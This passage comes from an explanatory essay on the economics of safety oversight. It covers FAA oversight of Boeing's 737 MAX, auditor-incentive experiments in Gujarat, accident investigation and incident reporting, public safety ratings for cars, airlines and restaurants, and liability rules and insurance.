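The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years to get aircraft without modern crew-alerting systems approved, but Congress lifted that deadline in December 2022, when Boeing was about to miss it with the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Boeing's chief executive had said earlier that year that the company might cancel the MAX 10. In return, Congress required other safety changes, including one that EASA had pressed for, a better way to detect false readings from the sensor that had triggered MCAS.

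The deadlines for these changes run from the FAA's approval of the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Ryan reports that 737s getting their first airworthiness certificates must have the changes from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. The compromise may have been better for safety than the original deadline, because it improves aircraft that are already flying. It also means that the last aircraft will get the changes more than ten years after the second crash.

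The law left Boeing in control of its employees' pay. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

### Missing bolts

The panel that blew off the Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024 covered an unused door. The NTSB found that the four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the panel the previous September so that a supplier could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded the removal, so nobody knew to check that the bolts had gone back in.

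When the Alaska aircraft was certified, Boeing had no authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. The FAA had taken over that job in 2019 and said in its log of decisions on the MAX that it would review each new aircraft in person. A government inspector therefore had to approve the Alaska aircraft, but the panel still blew off about ten weeks after delivery. By the end of production, interior panels hide parts like these, so an inspector relies on the factory's records. In this case the relevant record didn't exist, and changing who signed the final certificate could not have fixed that.

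Such a mistake is better caught on the factory floor, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the FAA's processes ineffective there too. According to AIN (2024), the agency did not use data to decide what to audit and had not done enough to ensure that Boeing and its suppliers could produce parts that matched the approved design. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off", with too much attention to paperwork and too few inspections.

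After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited MAX production to 38 a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing has since paid.

The production limit was potentially a far stronger incentive than the fine. If a MAX sells for about $55 million, preventing Boeing from building four more a month holds back $220 million in monthly revenue, about 70 times the fine. The limit also requires Boeing to show that the factory can handle higher output before it can build more. But it has an effect only when Boeing could otherwise exceed it, and for much of 2024 a strike and Boeing's own quality problems kept output below the limit.

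The FAA raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, and the limit had reached 47 by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). Boeing could not make full use of the higher limit. *Boeing's 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports that the company would miss its goal of delivering 500 MAX aircraft in 2026 and was still trying to stabilise production at 47 a month.

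### The July 2026 decision

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had taken away that authority for the MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Boeing's designs still needed FAA approval, and the agency issued type certificates for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in August and October.

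The FAA based its decision on a trial. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or its own inspectors did the work. The design was sensible because both groups checked aircraft from the same factories at nearly the same time. If Boeing's inspectors had been ignoring defects, they should have reported fewer than the FAA's did.

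But the trial could detect only fairly common differences. If Boeing was finishing about 50 of these aircraft a month, each side checked at most about 200. If one aircraft in 500 had a defect as serious as the missing bolts, even an inspector who never missed one would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding any in 200 aircraft. The two groups could also have reached similar findings because both overlooked the same hidden faults, as an FAA inspector evidently did in 2023.

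Boeing's employees also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, which gave them an unusually strong reason to be careful. That comparison ended when Boeing began signing the certificates every week. The FAA still audits the factories, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, argues that inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. Given what happened with the bolts, that is probably a better use of their time than signing certificates.

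Bedford told Reuters that the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the rules (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Collaboration can help inspectors learn about problems sooner, but Boeing and the FAA were collaborating closely when they approved MCAS.

The department's inspector general opened another audit in November 2026. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the audit will cover how the FAA oversees manufacturers' suppliers at home and abroad, which the office last audited in 2008. *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, from the trade site airliners.de, adds that the auditors will examine the FAA's revised method for assessing manufacturers' risks.

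### Paying the inspector from a common pool

Researchers have randomly assigned polluting factories in India to different kinds of inspector, which nobody has done with aircraft factories. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid these auditors, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the customer.

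Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed this. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds studies of development programmes. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system:

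- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent agencies repeated a random sample of their measurements;
- in the second year, accurate auditors earned a bonus.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, while the independent checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented them. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some of them worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

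Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is roughly enough to make a plant in the middle of the ranking cleaner than 58 per cent of the others. The plants that had polluted most made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

This is strong evidence that choosing and paying your own inspector can corrupt inspections. We can't tell which remedy mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of them together.

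A second experiment by the same team, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that simply adding inspections had much less effect. The regulator roughly doubled its visits to randomly chosen plants, but average pollution hardly changed. Its officials had already used their own judgement to visit the worst polluters, so the extra visits went mostly to plants that polluted less. This makes the FAA's failure to use data to target its audits look more serious, since sending more inspectors to the wrong parts of a factory may achieve little.

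### Would it work for aircraft?

Like Gujarat's old auditors, Boeing's employees are paid by the company they inspect. But Boeing has much more to lose by deceiving its inspectors. A plant that pollutes harms mainly its neighbours, whereas the two MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. False reports are therefore likely to be much rarer at Boeing than the Gujarat figures suggest.

Random rechecks should work well for finished parts, because an FAA inspector can open a panel and count the bolts, much as a second auditor can put a probe into the same chimney. The FAA could recheck a random 5 per cent of the aircraft that Boeing certifies, before the interior panels go in, and compare the results with Boeing's records. At 50 aircraft a month, that is only 30 rechecks a year, which would miss most individual mistakes but would soon catch an employee who falsified records on every aircraft.

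Rechecking a design is much harder than rechecking a measurement. When Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, an inspector could not measure the true figure with an instrument. Another team could run the test again with different pilots, but it would first have to know that the assumption mattered, which takes expertise in the particular aircraft. Assigning inspectors at random is also difficult because few engineers outside Boeing understand the flight controls of a 737, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from any chimney.

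Paying inspectors from a common pool seems easier to copy. Boeing could pay a fee to the FAA, which would then set the salaries of the unit's members and decide on their promotions. They could keep their knowledge up to date by continuing to work beside Boeing's designers. They might still hope to return to an ordinary job at Boeing, so this arrangement would reduce the company's influence without ending it. It would at least address the retaliation through pay that the expert panel described in 2024.

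None of these changes would have done much to prevent the Alaska Airlines panel accident. The auditors in Gujarat knew the truth and had a reason to hide it, but nobody at Renton seems to have known that the bolts were missing. Preventing that kind of accident depends more on workers recording what they remove, and on the FAA noticing when they don't.

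## Accident investigation, shared data and public ratings

Investigators discovered the missing bolts only after the panel blew off and they traced the aircraft's history. Information about a hazard can go to the airlines, manufacturers and regulators who can remove it, or to buyers, who can avoid it. In aviation it goes mostly to the industry, while car-safety bodies and restaurant inspectors also publish ratings for customers.

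### An investigator that cannot make rules

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, so the board's investigators might have to blame their own department for a crash. In 1974 Congress made the board independent, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly while it was part of another.

The NTSB still can't write safety rules, fine airlines or ground aircraft, which makes it easier for the board to criticise the FAA because it has no such decisions of its own to defend. The FAA writes the rules, approves the designs and runs air traffic control, so if it explained a crash honestly, it might have to blame one of its own decisions. The NTSB began its finding on the 2025 Washington collision with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, a criticism that FAA officials would have found much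 harder to make of their colleagues.

The board also ignores costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2016). It recommends whatever would have prevented the accident and leaves the regulator to decide whether the measure is worth the money. The FAA can get that decision wrong, as it probably did when it refused to require fire protection in cargo holds before the ValuJet crash. But accepting every recommendation would lead to mistakes too. The NTSB wanted child seats to be compulsory on aircraft, and that requirement would probably have caused more deaths on the road than it prevented in the air.

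The board relies on publicity to get its recommendations adopted. The FAA must answer each one within 90 days and explain any refusal. By 2016 the NTSB had made more than 14,300 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and about 82 per cent had led to changes that it found acceptable. That figure probably overstates its influence, because it counts a new warning label the same as a new collision-warning system, and cheap changes are easier to accept. Six months after the board issued 50 recommendations on the Washington collision, its chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many serious gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

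With only about 420 staff in 2016, the NTSB also needs help from the companies it investigates. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join an investigation as "parties". They help establish the facts and can submit their own analyses, but the board's staff write the conclusions. Boeing may know things about a 737 that nobody else does, but it may have billions of dollars at stake in the outcome. The board can expel a party that breaks the rules, though the Congressional Research Service still sees some risk that parties will sway the findings.

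The board has recently lost some of its protection from the White House. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. President Trump fired one member, Alvin Brown, in 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had stopped presidents from firing members of independent agencies at will (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). That case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but a judge has since upheld Brown's dismissal too (Moore, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, 2026).

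Board members who can lose their jobs for embarrassing the government have a reason to go easy on the FAA. They have shown little sign of doing so so far, since the board blamed the FAA for the Washington collision months after Brown's dismissal. Vacancies may be a more immediate problem. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that the board would shrink to three members that October unless a new one arrived in time.

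### Trading punishment for information

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

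The FAA started collecting reports of such incidents in May 1975. But a pilot who confesses to the FAA is confessing to the agency that can suspend her licence. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the FAA's money. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the terms. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

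- she broke the rule by mistake;
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no evidence that she is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent NASA a written report within ten days.

A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose the FAA catches one in 20 pilots who stray from their assigned altitude, and the penalty costs a pilot $5,000. Keeping quiet then costs her $250 on average, while confessing without protection would cost the full $5,000. Under NASA's scheme, confessing costs her nothing and removes the $250 expected penalty. The FAA gives up a small expected punishment and learns about a mistake it would probably never have discovered.

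Protection from punishment could make pilots careless, which is a form of moral hazard. The danger seems small here, because the scheme doesn't protect deliberate violations and pilots are themselves at risk in an accident. Pilots also have to trust NASA to keep their names secret. Its analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, return the strip with her name on it as proof that she filed a report, and destroy the original. NASA says nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

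The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives more than 10,000. Flying has not become 25 times more dangerous, so the number of reports is clearly a poor measure of risk. It depends on how many people know about the scheme, trust it and are willing to report. In February 2026 pilots sent about 69 per cent of the reports and mechanics only 3 per cent, so a system like this is probably much better at finding problems that pilots notice, such as a confusing chart, than those a mechanic would find, such as a missing bolt.

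### Did airlines agree not to compete on safety?

Many airlines run their own confidential reporting schemes for employees, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the airline, the union and the FAA typically review reports together. Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights, which can show, for instance, that crews often approach a certain runway too fast. A national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, pools this information across airlines.

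Pooling incident reports helps because one airline may see too few incidents to recognise a pattern. Suppose a badly designed approach leads to a dangerous mistake once in 50,000 landings. An airline that lands there 5,000 times a year will see the mistake about once a decade and may blame the pilot. Twenty such airlines sharing their reports will see it about twice a year and are much more likely to suspect the approach.

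In 1997, airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for hazards in this kind of data. According to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the group decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. As evidence, Higgins notes that airlines don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals.

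The lack of advertising is weak evidence that airlines agreed not to compete on safety, because each airline already had its own good reasons not to advertise it. Such an agreement would be worrying if it meant that airlines had promised not to outspend each other on safety. But Higgins describes an agreement to share information about hazards, which is much better for passengers.

The promise also required little sacrifice. When passengers can't tell which airline is safer, the safer one loses almost nothing by sharing its safety lessons. If they could tell, it would do better to keep those lessons secret, because helping its rival catch up would lose it that advantage.

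An airline that shares safety data can gain a good deal from it. Rivals fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a hazard that one airline finds today could bring down another's aircraft next year. Their aircraft can also collide, and a crash at one airline may frighten passengers away from all of them. But an airline learns from shared data only that a hazard exists. It still can't charge passengers for a remedy they don't notice, so the FAA may have to require it.

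### Do reports and pooled data save lives?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team aimed to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80 per cent in ten years, and the FAA later reported a fall of 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Worldwide, flying has become about twice as safe every decade, so a fall of about 50 per cent would have matched the trend. The team may deserve some credit for the rest, but airlines were also buying better aircraft, and with so few fatal crashes, chance can change the rate a lot. Higgins puts the recent risk for passengers on US airlines at less than 1 in 98 million, but that figure doesn't show what caused the improvement.

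It is easier to show that reports lead to fixes than that they prevent crashes. In 2023 a NASA alert about confusing markings prompted Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted cross on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to correct two charts that disagreed about which way aircraft should circle near a navigation beacon. Nobody can say whether either fix prevented a crash, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

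Peter Madsen and two colleagues studied airline accidents in American data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses that were obviously dangerous. Airlines did not improve after incidents that gave no clear warning of danger. This supports sharing lessons between rivals, but it also suggests that airlines may ignore the incidents that analysts most want them to notice, those whose danger is less obvious.

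The Washington collision shows that near-miss data can reveal a lot about a danger but may do little to prevent an accident. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that aeroplanes and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other near the airport 5.6 times a month. That amounts to about 480 close passes over the seven years to February 2025, during which there was one collision. Pilots and controllers had also filed more than 18 reports of close calls a year.

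Few of the people who could have acted on this evidence knew about it. The data systems had no common definition of a close pass. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and the Army's reporting system contained no near misses. The FAA had much of the data, but its air traffic managers did not recognise the danger. Price reports that their staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. Since 1976, NASA had protected people who reported mistakes, but this did not make it safe for FAA staff to complain about a helicopter route.

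### Crash tests and the cars built to pass them

If the industry won't act on what it knows, better-informed customers might force it to. A rating can improve safety only if it measures the real risk, reaches buyers while they are choosing, and is hard for firms to raise without making the product safer.

Crash tests for cars meet these conditions fairly well. The US government began publishing results with 1979 models and later turned them into star ratings, which now appear on new cars' window stickers. When the European programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997, carmakers protested that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so that July. The small Rover 100 got one star, its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. Rover would soon have had to replace the old design anyway, but customers had seldom stopped buying a car so quickly because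 it was unsafe.

The tests also predict deaths in real crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. Researchers can check this because tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year.

Carmakers sometimes design for the test, though. In 2012 the institute began driving cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. In a Toyota RAV4, the structure crumpled 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's.

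The rating had still done some good, because the makers had made drivers safer. The institute then started rating the passenger's side too, and many makers strengthened that as well. Testers also have to keep changing the test because once nearly all cars score well, buyers can't use the scores to compare them. By the late 2000s the US government was giving almost every new car four or five stars, so it made its tests harder for 2011 models.

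### Europe's list of banned airlines

In January 2004 an Egyptian charter aircraft belonging to Flash Airlines crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. The public then learned that Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002. The European Union responded with a common list of banned airlines, first published in 2006, and a rule that ticket sellers must tell passengers which airline will operate their flight.

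The EU's list separates airlines that the EU considers unsafe from all the others, but doesn't rank them. The EU bases its decisions on audits, inspections of aircraft at European airports and evidence about the regulator in the airline's home country. It also considers crashes, but can list an airline that hasn't had one. This approach suits a market in which people can identify very bad airlines but can't reliably compare ordinary ones.

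The list works as a ban within Europe, so passengers don't have to read it. It is useful to them mainly when they book flights elsewhere, such as a domestic flight in a country whose airlines can't fly to Europe. Probably few travellers check it then, so its main effect may be on governments and airlines that want access to European airports.

The EU often bans every airline from a country because it doesn't trust that country's regulator. A careful airline there has the same problem as the owner of a good car in Akerlof's market, since others judge it by the group. The EU reduces this problem by lifting the ban early for some airlines. It banned all Indonesian carriers in 2007, readmitted the national airline, Garuda, in 2009 and cleared the last of them in 2018. The ban gave Indonesia a strong reason to improve its oversight, but the FAA also downgraded the country in 2007, so it is hard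 to tell how much the ban contributed.

An airline that leaves the EU's list of banned carriers isn't necessarily one of the safest. The EU took Lion Air off the list in 2016, and two years later the airline had the first 737 MAX crash. The aircraft's design was a major cause, and passengers could not have learned about that from any airline rating.

### Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection in the window. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, and a score in the 80s earned a B.

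The grade cards seemed to have large effects. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores made no difference to a restaurant's revenue before the cards were introduced, but that afterwards an A brought in 5 per cent more than a B. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90, though part of that rise probably came from more lenient inspectors, because an implausible number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 per cent.

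To isolate the effect of the cards, Jin and Leslie compared changes in Los Angeles with changes in the rest of California, and changes in food-related illness with changes in other digestive illness. In simplified form, their estimate is

effect = (F_LA − F_CA) − (D_LA − D_CA)

where F is the change in food-related admissions after January 1998, D is the change in other digestive admissions, and CA means California without Los Angeles. In 1998 food-related admissions fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state. The method assumes that, without the cards, food poisoning in Los Angeles would have followed the same course as in the rest of California.

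Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that this assumption was wrong. Contaminated eggs had caused one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly in southern California. It peaked in about 1994 and was fading when the grades arrived. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell just as far:

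| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern California counties and found an equally large "effect" of grades, although none of those counties had changed its grading. They also found that food-related and other digestive illnesses had different trends outside Los Angeles, although the method depends on their sharing one. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, the effect disappeared.

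Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, agree that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could have happened to some extent, for instance in restaurant chains. But it is hard to see why the cards would have helped Orange County more than Los Angeles in 1998, and safer eggs explain the pattern much better.

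The grades may still have improved public health. A few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so better-designed studies can't detect even quite large effects, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores. Restaurants probably responded to the grades, but nobody knows how many illnesses that prevented. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified, someone cited the fall in food poisoning as a reason.

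The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho found restaurant grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among inspectors in New York. If a restaurant's grade depends on which inspector visits, diners learn little from it and the owner has less reason to clean the kitchen.

Where customers see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

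### Why airline rankings mislead

Airlines could show passengers a safety grade beside every fare, but crashes are too rare to distinguish ordinary airlines by safety. If ten airlines each made 5 million flights in a decade, all with a risk of one fatal crash per 10 million flights, typically about four would have a fatal crash and rank below the other six, even though all ten were equally safe.

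A longer record would help, but it would take too long to collect. Researchers would need data from about 90 million of an airline's flights to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was twice as dangerous as these ten. At 500,000 flights a year, that would take 180 years, and the airline's aircraft, pilots and managers would change many times in that period.

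Incidents are far more common than crashes and so provide more data for ranking airlines, but an airline can reduce its reported incidents by discouraging pilots from reporting them, which is cheaper than flying more safely. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people from the incident reports it collects. This makes the reports useless for ranking airlines but gives airlines less reason to silence their crews. If the airlines' names were published, the most honest airlines might rank last, and the industry would find it harder to learn about hazards like the one that led to the TWA 514 crash before they caused another.

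## Liability rules and insurance

Courts can make an airline pay for a crash, which gives it a reason to prevent accidents even if passengers can't tell which airline is safer. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

### One workshop, two rules

Suppose a workshop overhauls engines for private aircraft. If an engine fails in flight, the aircraft's owner loses $1 million. After the basic overhaul, the workshop can stop, test the engine for $1,000, or strip it down a second time for $3,000. Owners can't tell which it has done.

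| Extra care | Cost of care | Chance of failure | Expected harm | Workshop's cost under strict liability | Workshop's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Test | $1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | $3,000 | **$4,000** | **$1,000** |
| Second strip-down | $3,000 | 2 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

Testing is best overall because it brings the combined cost of care and expected harm down to $4,000. Under strict liability the workshop bears that whole sum, so it tests. It also tests under negligence if the court expects only a test, because skipping it would expose the workshop to $6,000 in expected damages, while testing costs $1,000 and leaves it owing nothing if the engine fails anyway.

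In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) sets out the general model and credits the result to a 1973 paper by Brown. The firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h the harm. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only h. To apply a negligence rule, it must also work out how much care was worthwhile and how much the firm took. If courts make mistakes about this, firms may take excessive care to avoid being found negligent.

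The two rules also affect prices differently. Under negligence, the workshop doesn't pay for the three engines in 1,000 that fail despite the test, so its price leaves out that $3,000 of expected harm. This does no damage if owners know the average risk and allow for it. But if they underestimate it, they buy too much, and if the victims are strangers, nobody allows for it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of careful taxi drivers who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit. Their fares are too low, so people take too many taxis. Strict liability corrects the price whatever customers believe, but only if money can make good the loss, which it can't when a passenger dies.

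### When owners can prevent accidents too

Suppose the aircraft's owner can have the engine oil checked for metal particles. The checks cost $500 and cut the chance of failure by a third. For an engine the workshop has tested, they prevent $1,000 of expected harm, so they are worth doing.

Under strict liability, an owner who expects full compensation has no reason to pay for precautions. Under negligence he does, because a workshop that has done its test is not liable and he bears the loss. He pays $500, which reduces his expected loss from $3,000 to $2,000. The total cost of harm and both parties' care is then $3,500, compared with $4,000 under strict liability.

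Under strict liability, courts can give an owner a reason to have the checks done by refusing him damages if he skips them. Lawyers call this a defence of contributory negligence. The workshop still tests, because testing and paying for the remaining failures costs it $3,000, while skipping the test would cost it $4,000.

Holding the workshop liable only if the owner has paid for the checks doesn't control how much he flies. Once he has paid, the workshop bears the cost of any failure, so he has no reason to give up a flight that is barely worth the risk. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on how careful the two sides were can get both of their activity levels right. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other can't achieve that.

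### When the workshop can't pay

If the workshop has only $300,000, it can't lose more than that. Under strict liability it then skips the test, because its expected damages without the test are $1,800, while the test and the remaining expected damages together cost $1,900. Under negligence it still tests, because spending $1,000 on the test frees it from the whole $1,800. Negligence is more robust because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing, rather than just being less likely to owe something. But the workshop will skip the test even under negligence if it has less than about $167,000.

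Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can check whether the workshop tests each engine. The insurer would charge $3,000 for a tested engine and $6,000 for an untested one, so the workshop would run the $1,000 test. If the insurer can't check, it must charge the same either way, and a fully insured workshop saves $1,000 by skipping the test. This is an example of moral hazard, in which someone who doesn't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it.

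Insurers usually respond by leaving the customer with part of the loss. If the workshop had to pay the first $400,000 itself, skipping the test would cost it $2,400 and testing would cost $2,200, so it would test. But a workshop with only $300,000 can't pay that much. Insurers therefore find it hardest to control carelessness in the firms that most need insurance.

### Four tests for lawsuits and inspectors

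A government could instead send an inspector to make sure the workshop tests its engines. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that should determine the choice between liability and regulation. Liability looks better if firms know more about the risk than the government does, can pay for the harm they cause, and are likely to be sued for it. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system. The next table applies these factors to three kinds of firm.

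| Test | Airline | Aircraft maker | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The airline about its own staff and maintenance, the regulator about hazards found elsewhere | The maker, often by a wide margin | The owner, but simple hygiene rules cover most of the risk |
| Can it pay? | Usually, with insurance | A large one can, a small one may not | Not after a big outbreak |
| Will victims sue? | Almost certainly after a crash | Probably, though perhaps decades after the design | Rarely |
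| What does it cost to run? | Few but expensive lawsuits, and constant inspection | Few but expensive lawsuits, and years of certification | A lawsuit costs more than most illnesses, and an inspection is cheap |

Restaurants are the clearest case for regulation. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it probably caused the harm, so a diner who falls ill after eating at three restaurants, all equally likely to be the source, can't win against any of them. Most diners wouldn't sue anyway. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing $1 would almost certainly prevent $100 of harm, but a lawsuit costs $200, so nobody sues and the firm doesn't take the precaution.

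For aircraft makers, liability works better than advance approval by a regulator because it gives them a reason to use what they know about their own designs. The FAA did not understand the 737 MAX's flight-control system well enough to judge it, but a court can still make Boeing pay for a crash. However, the damages from a crash can exceed a small maker's assets.

Airlines fall in between. A financially healthy airline can expect to pay for a crash, so it has a reason to act on what it knows about its own weaknesses. A lawsuit is little threat to an airline close to bankruptcy, but an inspector can act before a crash.

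In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about each firm's risk, and some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay damages. For example, a rule that every workshop must test its engines would impose that precaution even on a workshop too poor to pay damages. Liability would still give a richer workshop a reason to do more if it knew that a particular engine was unusually risky.

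### Is product liability worth what it costs?

Lawsuits are an expensive way to improve safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. At that rate, strict liability isn't worthwhile even in the workshop's case. Getting the workshop to test saves $2,000 per engine after paying for the test, but lawsuits over engines that still fail cost $3,000 per engine, so total costs would be lower with no test and no lawsuits.

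The benefit is smaller still if the workshop would have tested anyway. Polinsky and Shavell argue that we should count only the safety that liability adds beyond what customers and regulators already demand, and that liability probably adds little for many widely sold products. Customers can react strongly to danger. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Customers can also reward safety. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly because it fitted a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

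The available studies found no clear benefit from extra liability:

- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and their defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than in earlier decades.
- Graham found no detectable effect of product liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988.
- Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed the same.

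Liability also compensates victims, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that most Americans already have health and life insurance. They see a stronger case for liability when a product sells in small numbers, since the press and regulators give it less attention, and when the victims are bystanders, whose injuries don't drive away the firm's customers.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few crude studies can't justify giving up a whole body of law. Two earlier reviews of the same literature had reached no firm conclusion. Graham also examined specific vehicle safety improvements and judged that liability had contributed to most of them, but that other pressures would eventually have produced them all. In 1983 interviews, executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although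 they often couldn't tell what the courts required.

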